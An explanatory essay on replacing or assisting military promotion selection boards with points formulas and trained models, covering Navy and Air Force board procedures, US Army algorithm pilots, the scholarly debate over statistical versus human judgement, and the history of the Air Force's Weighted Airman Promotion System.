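# Replacing Personnel Selection Boards with Automated Decisions: What Is Gained, What Is Lost, and What Human Review Adds

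## What a selection board does and what automating one means

A selection board is a panel that reads candidates' records and decides, or recommends, whom to promote, appoint or hire. Armed forces rely on boards more than most employers do, because they promote almost all their senior leaders from within and have to compare large numbers of people of the same rank. A military board reads each candidate's performance reports, duty history, training, awards and disciplinary entries. Universities, police forces and companies run similar panels, usually on a smaller scale.

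Computers can now do part of this work, and in principle all of it. Some organisations use a points formula, a published rule that turns facts in the record into a score using weights chosen by people. Others have tried a trained model, a program that learns from past records and results how to score new records. In 2023 the US Army used an algorithm instead of a board to choose which officers to invite to its assessment for battalion command. Officials explained the change in DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* (2023). Whether an organisation gains from replacing a board depends a good deal on what the board was doing.

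### A Navy board from the files to the final vote

In the US Navy, promotion through the first three officer grades is mostly automatic for anyone who qualifies. Boards choose who is promoted to the next three grades, which are lieutenant commander, commander and captain. *Navy Promotion Decision-Making* (Corbett, 2024), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes one of these boards step by step.

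A Navy selection board starts with two documents. The precept gives general guidance for all of the year's boards, and the convening order specifies this board's members, the share of candidates they may select and the skills the Navy wants. A week before the members arrive, recorders (the staff who prepare the files and run the procedure) review every candidate's record. They check for gaps in the last five years of fitness reports, the Navy's performance evaluations, compare the grades on the summary sheet with the reports, and verify the awards. Then they load everything into the board's software.

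On the first day the members take an oath, learn the software and each receive a random share of the records. Each member reads these alone, marks up the summary sheet and grades each officer from A ("must select") through D ("probably not") to "No". The grade is only advice to the other members. The board votes in "the tank", a darkened room with several large screens, where the member who read the file briefs it while everyone else looks at the summary and votes on a handset. Voters choose 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 to show how confident they are in the candidate. Any vote above zero counts as a yes, according to a Navy explainer video on DVIDS, the US military's media service, and the head recorder calls out the number of yes votes and the overall confidence.

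Most members therefore vote on a record that one colleague has read closely and they have not. According to *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management* (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a dedicated reader makes the board less likely to overlook something relevant but also makes it more likely that one reader's idiosyncrasies will determine an officer's career.

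When the members have voted on every record, the software ranks the results from highest to lowest on a chart called the scattergram. Generally, the board tentatively selects everyone who scores 90 or above and drops everyone below 50. If the score is a simple average, a candidate with six votes of 100 and two of 50 scores 87.5, so two lukewarm votes are enough to keep someone the other six members thought excellent from being tentatively selected.

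The records in between go to "the crunch", where a second member reads each one and adds notes in another colour. If the first reader came from a different specialty than the candidate, the second must know the candidate's specialty. The board then hears a new briefing and votes again, repeating the process until it has filled its places or finds nobody else who meets the standard. Candidates for early promotion get a quicker yes-or-no vote without an individual briefing. Finally, the board votes on the whole list, every member signs it, and it goes up for approval, with the Senate last.

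### The Air Force method

Members of Air Force promotion boards score files first and discuss them only if they disagree, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Officer Promotions and Selective Continuation* (2024). Before scoring the current candidates, they do a trial run on other files, compare their scores, and discuss why they differ. One point that comes up, according to Hanson's *Officials offer peek into officer promotion boards* (2011), is that a reprimand early in a lieutenant's career may deserve less weight than one that a major received.

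Members score the real records by secret ballot, without discussion, on a scale from 6 ("lowest in potential") to 10 ("absolutely superior") in half-point steps. But if two voting members differ by 2 points or more on the same record, the result is a "split". All the voting members must then be in the room and may discuss the record, though only those whose scores are split may change them. The threshold is a choice, and the service's enlisted boards typically used 1.5 points, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *How well do you understand the AF enlisted evaluation board process?*

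This gives the board something closer to several independent opinions of each officer than the Navy's briefings do, but it requires every voting member to score the file instead of hearing a colleague's account of it.

Staff add up the members' scores and rank the candidates from strongest to weakest on an order of merit list. The number of places then fixes the cut line, below which nobody is selected. An invented example shows how the Air Force handles ties and near-ties around that line. Suppose five members have scored 100 officers for 60 places. Fifty-two officers have totals of 42 or more, another 14 have 41.5, and 11 have 41. Taking all 14 would exceed the quota, so the first line falls below the top 52, and eight places remain. The 25 officers with 41.5 or 41 form the "gray zone", and the board scores them again to fill those eight places.

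Before it does so, staff run a checklist over the files. If an officer near or above the line has a court-martial conviction, a reprimand or a removal from command on file, the record goes back to the members for another score. So does the record of an officer below the line who holds the Medal of Honor, was a prisoner of war or has a "Definitely Promote" recommendation. The members may give the same score again. The board president also reads the records just under the gray zone and can add one to it if its score looks inconsistent with the board's instructions. The checklist is already a mechanical rule inside a human process, since it picks out records for a second look and the members decide how to score them.

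### Below the cut line

Air Force officers compete only within their own category, so each category has its own cutoff, and a middling record could meet the cutoff in one category but not in another. *Airmen Faced Less Competition for Promotion to Lieutenant Colonel in 2024*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that one year's board selected 280 of 472 candidates (59 per cent) in combat support, 547 of 1,145 (48 per cent) in air operations and special warfare, and 29 of 73 (40 per cent) in nuclear and missile operations.

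Missing it matters more than it would in most jobs. US officers serve under a system known as "up or out", which the Navy adopted in 1916 and Congress extended to all the services in 1947. An officer whom the board passes over normally gets another chance the next year. One who fails twice becomes liable to involuntary separation, as Corbett notes. The second chance is thin. In one round of Air Force promotions after 2021, boards selected about 75 per cent of majors at the normal point in their careers and 13 per cent of those on a later look, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. (Some of that gap is to be expected, since everyone in the second group had already lost once.)

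The services have ways around the rule. The Air Force can hold another board to keep officers it has twice passed over. The Army is also testing a looser system for its doctors and dentists, who will get up to five chances at each grade (Brown and Eggerton, 2025, *Army launches ‘adaptive promotion model’ pilot for officers*).

Like a military board, a civilian hiring panel reads files against a set of criteria, scores or sorts the applicants, and stops when the vacancies are filled. But a company that dislikes its shortlist can advertise again or recruit from a competitor, while a Navy board cannot consider outside candidates for the ranks it fills. An applicant whom a company turns down can also try elsewhere, but no other employer hires naval commanders. Hiring panels usually interview applicants, whereas an Air Force board works from the officer's record, any letter the officer sends,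 and any information the Secretary of the Air Force supplies. Its members may use personal knowledge only on matters that the record documents or the rules allow. This makes the board's work easier to automate, because nearly everything it may consider is already in a file.

Both kinds of panel can make false rejections and false selections. Suppose ten majors compete for four places, and the four who would do best are Adams, Baker, Chen and Diaz. If the board picks Adams, Baker, Chen and Evans, then rejecting Diaz is a false rejection and choosing Evans is a false selection. When the number of places is fixed, each false selection also causes a false rejection, because it takes a place from someone who should have had it.

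An early screen differs because the board reviews only the candidates who pass it. If a program cuts the ten majors to six before the board sits and keeps Evans, the board can still turn Evans down. If the program removes Diaz, the board never sees the file, and however careful it is, it can't help Diaz unless someone goes back through the rejects. In practice nobody knows which four majors are the right ones, and the organisation only sees how those it selects do the job. If it selects Evans and not Diaz, it never learns how Diaz would have done.

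### Five tasks that a machine could take over

The Navy and Air Force boards follow different procedures but do the same five things: check that candidates are eligible, summarise their records, score them, rank them and decide. A computer can do any one of these while people do the rest.

Checking eligibility is the easiest task to automate. It means confirming that a soldier has attended the required course or held the required job, and the result will be correct if the data are. In October 2025, officials explained in Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* that the Army wants software to do this for its sergeants' boards.

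Software can summarise too. The Marine Corps' Digital Board Room highlights in yellow the entries that the board's instructions single out, such as a tour as a recruiter. Corbett recommends that the Navy automate parts of its own record review. Gelder and colleagues point out that since 2013 Defense Department policy has explicitly allowed promotion boards to consider "automated computer summaries" of an officer's record. A summary influences whoever relies on it. A program that summarised records in place of the Navy's briefer would have some of the briefer's influence over every candidate at once.

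Most of the judgement lies in scoring, and researchers have shown that a program can produce a score without a board. In *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, built a tool that used the text of Air Force performance reports to predict who would be promoted to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and how a separate board would score officers for military schooling. Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System*, extended the tool to senior enlisted personnel and found that it worked best when it combined the text with ordinary personnel data. They recommend it as an aid to human decision-makers, but a program that predicts a board's results well could also be used in place of the board.

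Once candidates have scores, ranking them requires no intelligence. The Army already ranks its junior enlisted soldiers by points they earn for things like fitness, weapons qualification and awards. In a May promotion memo, the U.S. Army (2026) describes an order of merit list for each occupation, sorted from the highest promotion score to the lowest.

Deciding can be just as mechanical. With a finished list and 60 vacancies, it means taking the first 60 names. It becomes a separate act of judgement only if somebody with the power to change the result reviews those names. The five tasks therefore differ greatly in how much they affect the outcome. An organisation that automates only ranking is just sorting scores that people have already given, while one that automates scoring has handed over most of the outcome, even if a general still signs the list.

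### A scale of automation

These combinations can be laid out by how much they leave to the machine.

| Degree of automation | What the machine does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Condenses or highlights each record | Score every candidate and decide |
| Advisory score | Puts its own score beside each record | Score every candidate and decide, with the machine's score in view |
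| Screening out | Removes candidates it finds ineligible or weak | Judge those who remain |
| Ranking | Produces the whole order of merit list | Review some or all of the list and approve it |
| Full automation | Scores, ranks and applies the cut line | Set the rules beforehand; judge no individual case before the decision takes effect |

Every row except the last allows human review, in which a person who can change the result examines some or all of the cases before it takes effect, but none guarantees that this happens. Gelder and colleagues draw their main line between using a computer to synthesise information and letting it act on that information. On this scale, the line falls between the advisory score and screening out. They add that people can erase the line by accepting whatever the machine produces. A board that simply copies down the advisory score has, in effect, fully automated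 the decision.

Screening out treats candidates in the same competition differently. A human board assesses those who get through, while the rest are rejected by a fully automated decision unless a person checks the rejections.

The scale also leaves out how much is at stake. In *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, a RAND study for the Air Force, Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024) treat the machine's influence and the importance of the decision as separate factors, and advise the service to increase one or the other gradually. On that view, a fully automatic choice of who attends a short course might be a safer start than an advisory score for promotion to colonel.

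### Where the US services stand in late 2026

The Army has gone furthest. Its command algorithm is the first of several hurdles, and the officers who pass it go on to a long assessment by people. Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy, who leads Army Human Resources Command, said at the October 2025 conference covered by Task & Purpose that the Army had used algorithms in this way for four years. In one of those years, the algorithm passed over military intelligence officers because of how their branch words its evaluations, and staff had to invite more than 30 people it had missed. Staff considered these false rejections, and the officers were invited only because someone checked the algorithm's results.

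At the same conference, the Army described a pilot for its sergeants' boards, part of what MeriTalk calls a broader programme of board reform. Software checks prerequisites, scores evaluation reports and removes soldiers who have little chance of selection, so that the board can spend its time on the rest. Officials said that people would be able to override the software at each step, and that using it for officer promotions would require further authority from Congress. The Army's automation therefore extends to screening out for sergeants and for command, and to ranking for junior soldiers. A formula determines junior soldiers' points, but local boards still meet to consider them.

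In August 2026, Salesforce said that Human Resources Command had approved the company's autonomous AI agents for work with sensitive information (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*). Using agents for administrative work does not by itself move the Army along the scale.

The Air Force is still experimenting, and its position is less clear. In May 2026 Military Times listed "promotion board screening and ranking" among the new uses of AI that the service's senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, had mentioned. Wolfe's quoted words were more modest. He said that the service was "not letting AI pick" officers and was automating background work so that the human reader could see a record more easily. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*, covering the same remarks, reports that he described experiments examining how the service ran promotion boards and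 chose award winners in the past. The Air Force is therefore at the summary stage for now, with RAND's scoring tool available if it wants to go further.

The Navy has moved least toward automating its boards. In April 2026 its officials said they were expanding a pilot program that recommends sailors' next jobs, which is a separate decision from promotion. On the officer boards Corbett describes, the software displays records, collects votes and sorts the results, while the members summarize and score the records themselves.

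## Replacing the board, keeping it, or reviewing the machine's list

The US services have automated their boards' work to different degrees, but people still make the final choice of officers in all of them. Some psychologists and legal scholars would let a rule decide more often than organisations now do. Others think an organisation owes each candidate a human judgement. Most officials who run boards want a machine to score or rank the records and people to check the result. Few of the scholars had promotion boards in mind. Their examples come mainly from parole, university admissions, medicine and the courts, and some apply to boards better than others.

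### Replace the board

The case for replacement goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared how well experts and statistical rules predict what people will do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Meehl set up the comparison. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure that a clerk or computer could carry out turns the data into an answer. In clinical prediction, an expert judges the data by a process they can't fully explain. Both methods must start from the same information, and the question must have a short list of possible answers, as does the question of whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. Whether a major will do well as a lieutenant colonel also qualifies, provided someone can define doing well.

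The rule can be very crude. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had held a job, and added up the scores. He hoped this would make parole decisions fairer and less political.

Researchers have since run many comparisons of rules with experts, but Recht thinks the rule wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. Take all the majors whose records look the same on the data available, and suppose that 70 per cent of such majors turn out well. Penalise each forecast by the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the forecaster gives every major in the group the same probability *p*, the average penalty is

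0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*²

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.7. If a board gives half of these majors 0.9 and the other half 0.5, for reasons unrelated to how they turn out, its average penalty is 0.25. The board can get below 0.21 only if its members can tell, from information missing from the data, which of the majors will succeed.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that experts know what to look for in a file and whether each fact counts for or against a candidate, but are bad at combining the facts. One of his examples compares a graduate applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Most people agree that a higher score can make up for lower grades, but few know how much higher it must be. A board has the same trouble when it weighs an excellent tour in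 command against a missing staff course. Dawes wanted experts to choose the factors and then combine them by simple addition. He argued that even equal weights would work, although nobody had optimised them.

Armed forces have no agreed measure of a good colonel to which they could fit a formula. Dawes considered a similar problem in universities, which want to admit students who will flourish over a whole career but would have to wait 20 years to find out who did. He suggested that flourishing probably goes with intelligence, past accomplishment and an "ability to snow one's colleagues". Applicants' files contain a measure of each, in test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, and a formula that adds these together needs no data on outcomes.

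He also described a way to build a formula from the experts themselves. Someone fits weights to an expert's past ratings, then uses those weights in place of the expert. The formula is meant to keep the expert's general policy and drop the day-to-day variation. Training a program on a board's old scores follows the same reasoning.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, made that variation their main subject. Noise is their word for unwanted differences between judgements that ought to agree, as when two judges give different sentences for the same crime, or one doctor decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. They wrote in a New York Times essay, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021), that mood, tiredness and even the weather can have small but detectable effects on a judge's decisions. They count hiring among the judgements affected by noise. *Shutting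 Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review essay on the book, points out that they also hold that noise and bias (consistent error in one direction) add to the total error independently.

Suppose, for example, that a record deserves 8 on the Air Force's scale, and five different boards would give it 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9. Their average is right, but their mean squared error is 0.5. A rule that gives the record 7.5 every time is always half a point too low, but its mean squared error is only 0.25. However, the rule makes the same mistake about every officer with that kind of record. If it marks everyone down by half a point, the ranking stays the same. If it marks down only some officers, and most of them belong to one branch, that branch loses places.

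Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, adds that noise is unfair as well as inaccurate, because people in the same situation are treated differently. He grants that an algorithm can reproduce discrimination in its data or in the outcome it predicts. But an organisation can test a rule for discrimination in ways it can't test a board, because board members can't reread a file as though they had never seen it. It can run last year's files again, change a single entry to see its effect, or raise the weight on command experience and list who would gain or lose a place. If the rule is a points formula, anyone can also read the weights.

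Many people who accept a formula still want to allow exceptions. Dawes was wary of exceptions because a university that admits someone with a low score for a special talent must reject someone with a higher score, whose own talents nobody examined. The same problem arises wherever the number of places is fixed. Meehl proposed recording each claim by an expert that a case is different, then checking how often such claims turn out right. He would ignore an expert who still did worse than the actuarial table. His book ends with the sentence "Always the actuary will have the final word." On this view, letting people override a rule makes decisions less accurate unless those people have passed Meehl's test.

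Dawes thought using a formula was also more ethical. He once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview, and ask how they could tell what she was like. His answer was that they couldn't, with or without an interview. He called it "cognitive conceit" to suppose that ten minutes with a folder is fairer than grades that sum up years of work. A formula also doesn't have to be perfect to be worth adopting. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, describe officials' own procedures as "human algorithms" and ask, case by case, whether digital ones would work better.

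No armed force appears to advocate replacing the board for final officer promotions. The nearest thing to a military advocate is a Coast Guard officer giving a personal view in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Automating the Coast Guard’s Officer Personnel Management Branch*. The officer, who has never served in that branch, proposes automating much of its work and suggests in a single sentence that the service might eventually "automate the actual boards and panels themselves", which would save staff and make the process more consistent.

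The Army wanted to learn whether an algorithm could "effectively replace" a selection board, but that board was only an early screen that chose whom to invite to the Army's command assessment. Federal News Network attributed the quoted phrase to Kristin Saling, an official involved in the trial.

### Keep the board

Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for human judgement. Suppose that, according to an actuarial table, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chances near zero, but the table doesn't account for broken legs. Adding them wouldn't help much, because next time the decisive fact could be a funeral or a flood. Even if unusual facts of some kind turn up fairly often, each one is too rare for anyone to estimate its proper weight from past cases.

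Military records can also contain "broken-leg" cases, in which a rare fact should override a formula's prediction. For example, a captain might have one bad report from a commander whom the Army later removed for falsifying evaluations. A board member who read both the report and the record of the removal would discount the report. A formula would count it like any other unless its designer had anticipated the possibility.

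It is hard to say how often this helps a promotion board. In Meehl's example, the observer has information that the table lacks. An Air Force board works almost entirely from the file, so the broken leg has to be in the record or in a letter from the officer. Programs can also use more of the record than they once could. Recht notes that large language models can now process detailed health records, whereas computers in the 1980s could barely recognise printed characters. That leaves board members to catch facts that are on file but that nobody foresaw. Meehl accepted that experts can notice such facts, but wanted to count how often they were right. A member who finds such an exception in every tenth file is probably doing more harm than good.

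Other defenders of human judgement care less about prediction. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A trained model generalises from earlier cases. If it marks a major down for taking a staff course by correspondence, that is because earlier majors who studied that way got lower scores, whatever this major's reasons were. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a related argument about judges. Predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns in whole populations, while the law's credibility has rested on careful evaluation of the individual.

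The dispute is older than computers. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport wrote that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that *this* delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because the causes lie in that person's life. Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar objection to statistics in medicine by pointing out that if every patient is unique, doctors have nothing to go on either, since they too choose treatments by what they have seen happen before. Recht, who quotes both, places Meehl between the two but closer to Hill.

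Hill's reply applies to boards as well. A colonel who reads a file and thinks this major will make a good commander is relying on memories of other majors. Individual justice is therefore more convincing as a duty to look for whatever the general pattern misses than as a ban on generalising. It also fits promotion a little awkwardly, because a court can sentence one defendant without thinking about the next, while a board with 60 places has to compare its candidates, however carefully it reads each file.

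Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that the flaws in human decisions don't show that a machine would decide better, though advocates of automation often reason this way. They add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Deciding how long an old reprimand should count against an officer involves such considerations, because it depends partly on what the officer will do next and partly on when the service ought to forgive.

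Air Force boards have instructions to judge the "whole person". According to War on the Rocks, a defence publication, job performance matters most and seven other factors, including leadership, count equally. As written, that is nearly a formula, and Dawes would presumably have asked the members to score the eight factors and let a clerk add them up. A defender of boards would answer that the file contains no number for leadership, so somebody has to read the reports to judge it. Dawes would have agreed that somebody has to read them, since he thought experts did this well. The disagreement is about what should happen after the members have judged each factor.

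A board can also respond to new instructions at once. If the Navy decides this year that it needs officers who understand drones, board members can look for them in the files, while a model trained on earlier selections has few examples to learn from. Someone could change the weights in a points formula, but would have to guess by how much. Recht warns that statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change, and that organisations often fail to maintain them. He also expects people who defer to rules all day to lose some of their expertise. Senior officers who stop reading records might in time become worse at writing the selection rules.

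A minister or service chief who wants a board to promote a favourite has to win over several sworn members, who have some legal protection and any of whom may refuse or complain. In the Air Force, members also score in secret. With an algorithm, it might be enough to pressure whoever sets the weights. The Coast Guard officer takes the opposite view and likes the idea of a computer because nobody can use personal relationships to influence it. The same essay complains that a few staff officers have "immense influence" because they decide who sits on boards. Both systems are therefore vulnerable to pressure on whoever picks the members or the weights. A change to the weights can at least be traced if someone keeps the old versions, whereas a private conversation with a board member may leave no record.

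The officers a board selects will command people who had no say in the choice and may have to risk their lives on it. Those people may accept the choice more readily if it came from seniors who have done the job, and their acceptance has value. But public resistance to machines can be strong, and yielding to it can make decisions less accurate. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions under community pressure, and its hit rate fell sharply.

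Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people have any general right to a human decision, although European data protection law has moved towards one. He considers four possible grounds for it:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the population
- the person concerned might have an interest in taking part and in hearing and giving reasons
- a machine's decision might lack proper reasoning or attention to the individual
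- automated decisions might harm society more widely

Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people design the system, so the real dispute is about when people take part. He would limit machines to decisions that are made in large numbers and have enough past cases to support good predictions, and he expressly includes hiring. Within those limits he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. In the usual statistical sense, a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the candidates it rates as 70 per cent likely to succeed do so.

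The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads Huq as arguing that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. Adam-Prassl (2026) goes further in *The Right to a Human Decision*, finding that the European right has failed to serve every purpose he examines, from accuracy to individual dignity. He wants the law to support human agency by other means.

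These are all arguments about rights. An army can also keep its boards because it believes that soldiers trust them more or that they choose better commanders, without claiming that any officer has a right to one.

### Have people review the machine's list

Recht says Meehl hoped to improve care and make clinicians' lives easier by letting them automate part of the job. Meehl never wanted to abolish experts, and Recht says he thought their expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. The US services now make a similar point. MeriTalk reported that Col. Tom Malejko, the chief talent analytics officer at Army Human Resources Command, said of the pilot for sergeants' boards, "This is not about replacing people."

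The Army mainly argues that software would save board members' attention. Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy said that sergeants' boards have to give an order of merit score even to soldiers who are not yet competitive, and that the number of records had become unmanageable. Malejko wants software to apply the clear-cut criteria so that members can concentrate on areas "where really only humans can make a good judgment call", Task & Purpose reported. This works only if the software correctly identifies the easy cases. The Army's command algorithm once failed to do so, wrongly treating the intelligence officers it missed as easy rejections.

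Rampy answers that people improve the program as well as correct its results. Staff find the officers the program missed, and the Army retrains it. By her account, the number missed has fallen from more than 30 in one year to fewer than five a year. That is encouraging, although the count can include only the officers somebody noticed. The Army also keeps names, branches and ranks out of the scoring software for sergeants. Leaving out the branch may not be enough, because the wording of reports can still differ by branch, as the intelligence officers found.

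David Wolfe of the Air Force wants software to make records clearer and people to keep making the choice. He hopes more for better decisions than for fewer files. According to Military Times, he told an audience in May 2026 that the service does "replacement management" when it should be managing talent, and that its rules too often put the wrong person in a job.

Two Air Force officers, a lieutenant colonel and a brigadier general, have made the fullest military case for sharing the work between a panel and a model. In *Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Newton and Masaitis describe the panel that picks candidates for squadron command in Air Force Special Operations Command. About 15 colonels and generals each score several hundred records over several days. This often leaves only part of the last few days to discuss who would suit which squadron, and the panel doesn't get to everybody. Newton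 and Masaitis propose that a neural network score and rank the records first, so that the panel has time to consider the officers near the cut line and plan the careers of the people it selects. Members would still score 10 to 20 per cent of the records by hand to check the model.

They think it would be wrong to hand the decision over to a model completely. Nobody can easily see how a neural network arrives at a score, so it may reproduce a bias by race or gender without anyone realising. They do see an advantage in a model that imitates the panel, because the command can use it to look for the panel's own biases. They also say that no model can replace what senior officers know about the candidates' skills and behaviour.

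That last reason is stronger for choosing squadron commanders than for promotion. The special operations panel can draw on what its members know of the candidates and their squadrons. Rules restrict the use of personal knowledge on an Air Force promotion board, so reviewers there would mostly work from the same file as the program and would have to read it better to add anything.

RAND advises raising either the machine's influence or the stakes of the decision gradually, keeping value and risk in balance. The Air Force could do this in two ways. It could stay with one important decision, such as promotion to colonel, and increase the machine's influence in steps. A program might begin by summarising performance reports, the kind of help Schulker and colleagues would develop first, then show the board an advisory score, and only later rank the candidates. Or the Air Force could let a program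 rank candidates from the beginning, but only for minor decisions, and move on to more important ones if that went well.

RAND wants the Air Force to test each system's accuracy and fairness, and whether people can explain its results. It also recommends publishing the acceptable limits for each class of decision, to encourage adoption. Publishing the limits early would also make them harder to relax after a system fails to meet them.

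Starting with minor decisions is sensible, but success with them may not predict success with major ones. The Air Force learns within weeks how well the people it selected for a short course performed, while a promotion to colonel can take years to judge. Officers also have more reason to tailor their records for a promotion than for a short course. The Army instead gave its command algorithm substantial influence over an important decision from the start.

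Human review is unlikely to satisfy either of the other camps. In 1979 Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to choose applicants, and all four used it only as a first screen, with people choosing among those above the cut. Dawes thought this showed how reluctant people were to trust the formula. The Army now describes much the same arrangement. The human stage brings back inconsistent judgement at the point where the candidates are hardest to tell apart. Someone who values individual justice has the opposite worry, that a busy reviewer will approve the ranked list without really considering each person. Adam-Prassl also thinks that putting humans in the loop is not enough by itself. Review helps only if the reviewers change the right cases and leave the others alone, which is hard for people who turned to the machine mainly because they were short of time.

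### Where the three positions part

The supporters of each position would answer these questions differently:

- Working from the same records, does a rule choose people who do better in the job than those a board would have chosen?
- When people have the power to change a machine's result, do they mostly correct its mistakes or add their own?
- How much of the board's time does automation save, once somebody has to build the software, maintain it and check its results?
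- Is it worse to make scattered mistakes, as boards do, or to make the same mistake about everyone with a certain kind of record?
- If no person judged the case, who answers to the candidate for the result?

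## What happened where points formulas took over selection

The US Air Force has promoted junior sergeants by points formula for more than half a century, and the Indian Army has used one for its senior officers since January 2009. Both services wanted candidates to see how selection worked and to trust it. Human judgement remained in both systems, but much of it moved into the performance reports used to calculate the scores, where it is harder to correct.

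### How the Air Force built its formula

Until the late 1960s, boards of three or five members chose which enlisted airmen to promote. Each member gave every airman's folder between 1 and 10 points, and staff added up the points, ranked the airmen and filled each specialty's quota from the top. In early 1968 Air Force researchers built a formula to replace the boards, as Koplayy recounts in *Field Test of the Weighted Airman Promotion System* (1969). They asked 15 officers and 16 senior sergeants to judge more than 2,000 airmen up for promotion to technical sergeant. Then they looked for the formula weights that best reproduced the rankings of the largest group of judges who were consistent and agreed with one another, a method much like the one Dawes later described.

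The result was the Weighted Airman Promotion System, which adds up points for six factors. The maximum points had barely changed when RAND reviewed the system in Keller, Robson and colleagues (2014), *Promoting Airmen with the Potential to Lead*.

| Factor | Maximum points, 1969 | Maximum points, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance reports | 135 | 135 |
| Specialty knowledge test | 95 | 100 |
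| Promotion fitness exam | 95 | 100 |
| Time in grade | 60 | 60 |
| Time in service | 40 | 40 |
| Decorations | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 450 | 460 |

The specialty test covers the airman's own trade, and the promotion fitness exam covers general subjects such as leadership, regulations and Air Force history. In the 1969 version, airmen earned half a point for each month in grade, and the Medal of Honor was worth 15 points, the same as two and a half years in grade. Koplayy admitted that any such system is "in a sense an arbitrary judgment" by the people who set the weights. But an airman who missed promotion could at least see which factor he had scored low on.

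### The Alaskan field test

The Air Force still had to decide whether to keep a board's score as a seventh factor, worth up to 100 points. Koplayy tested this on 2,835 airmen in Alaska who were eligible for promotion and already had board scores. After excluding those with missing test scores or faulty data, 2,290 remained. Koplayy ranked the airmen in each grade twice, once by the formula alone and once with the board's score added, and counted how many would be promoted under both rankings.

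In the lowest grade, 467 of the 478 airmen selected with the board's score would also have been selected without it. The overlap was about 91 per cent in the next two grades, and 40 out of 46 among technical sergeants competing for master sergeant. Koplyay concluded that the board's score was unnecessary. It also made rejections harder to explain, because airmen couldn't see what had gone into it.

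These figures are less conclusive than they seem. The two rankings shared 450 of their 550 points, so they were bound to be similar. In the lowest grade, 478 of 555 airmen could be promoted, so any two promotion lists would have shared at least 401 names. In the highest grade, the lists shared 40 of 46 names, so six promotions would have gone to different people. The study also took the formula and its weights as given. It didn't compare the formula's choices with the boards', which the service left to a separate report.

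The board's score made little difference mainly because it varied so little. In every grade, the five-member boards' scores averaged between 70 and 76 out of 100, with a standard deviation of seven to nine points. The tests counted as percentiles, which spread candidates over nearly the whole range. When Koplyay doubled the board's maximum to 200 points, the overlap rose in three of the four grades, reaching 46 out of 46 in the highest. Giving the board more weight should have made the two rankings less alike, so it would be a mistake to rely on these overlap figures.

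The test did expose some weaknesses in boards. At one base, three-member boards gave airmen in the lowest grade an average score of 64, while five-member boards gave them 79. In another grade, 66 airmen tied at the cutoff board score, and only 29 of them were promoted. The Air Force later promoted airmen as far as master sergeant without a board.

### When nearly everyone has top marks

A factor in a points formula influences the result only if candidates differ on it. Suppose two technical sergeants have equal seniority and perfect reports, which give each of them 135 points. One scores 140 on the two tests together and the other scores 120. The first finishes 20 points ahead even if the second is a much better leader, because their reports earned the same points.

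Air Force commanders inflated their ratings until some 90 per cent of airmen received 5 out of 5, known as a "firewall 5", according to Air Force Times' *Promotion quotas launch Nov 30* (2015). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Subtle Art of Evaluation* reports that critics had long complained that report scores were so similar that the tests counted for too much, and that personnel officials disagreed. RAND's analysis supports the critics. Keller and colleagues found that the two tests and time in grade accounted for a median of 83 per cent of the influence on who became a master sergeant across specialties, although they carry only 57 per cent of the available points.

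The tests had a similar problem. The service didn't standardise their scores, so according to RAND's *The Weighted Airman Promotion System*, the weight of test-taking and seniority varied more or less at random between specialties. If mechanics' scores ranged from 40 to 90 and cooks' from 60 to 70, for example, the test would decide many more promotions among mechanics, though nobody at headquarters had chosen to give it more weight there.

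In 2015 the Air Force introduced quotas for the top two ratings. Commanders could give "promote now" to at most 5 per cent of eligible airmen in each junior grade. They could give the next rating, "must promote", to 15 per cent of those competing for staff sergeant and 10 per cent of those competing for the two grades above, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Are you in the 5*.

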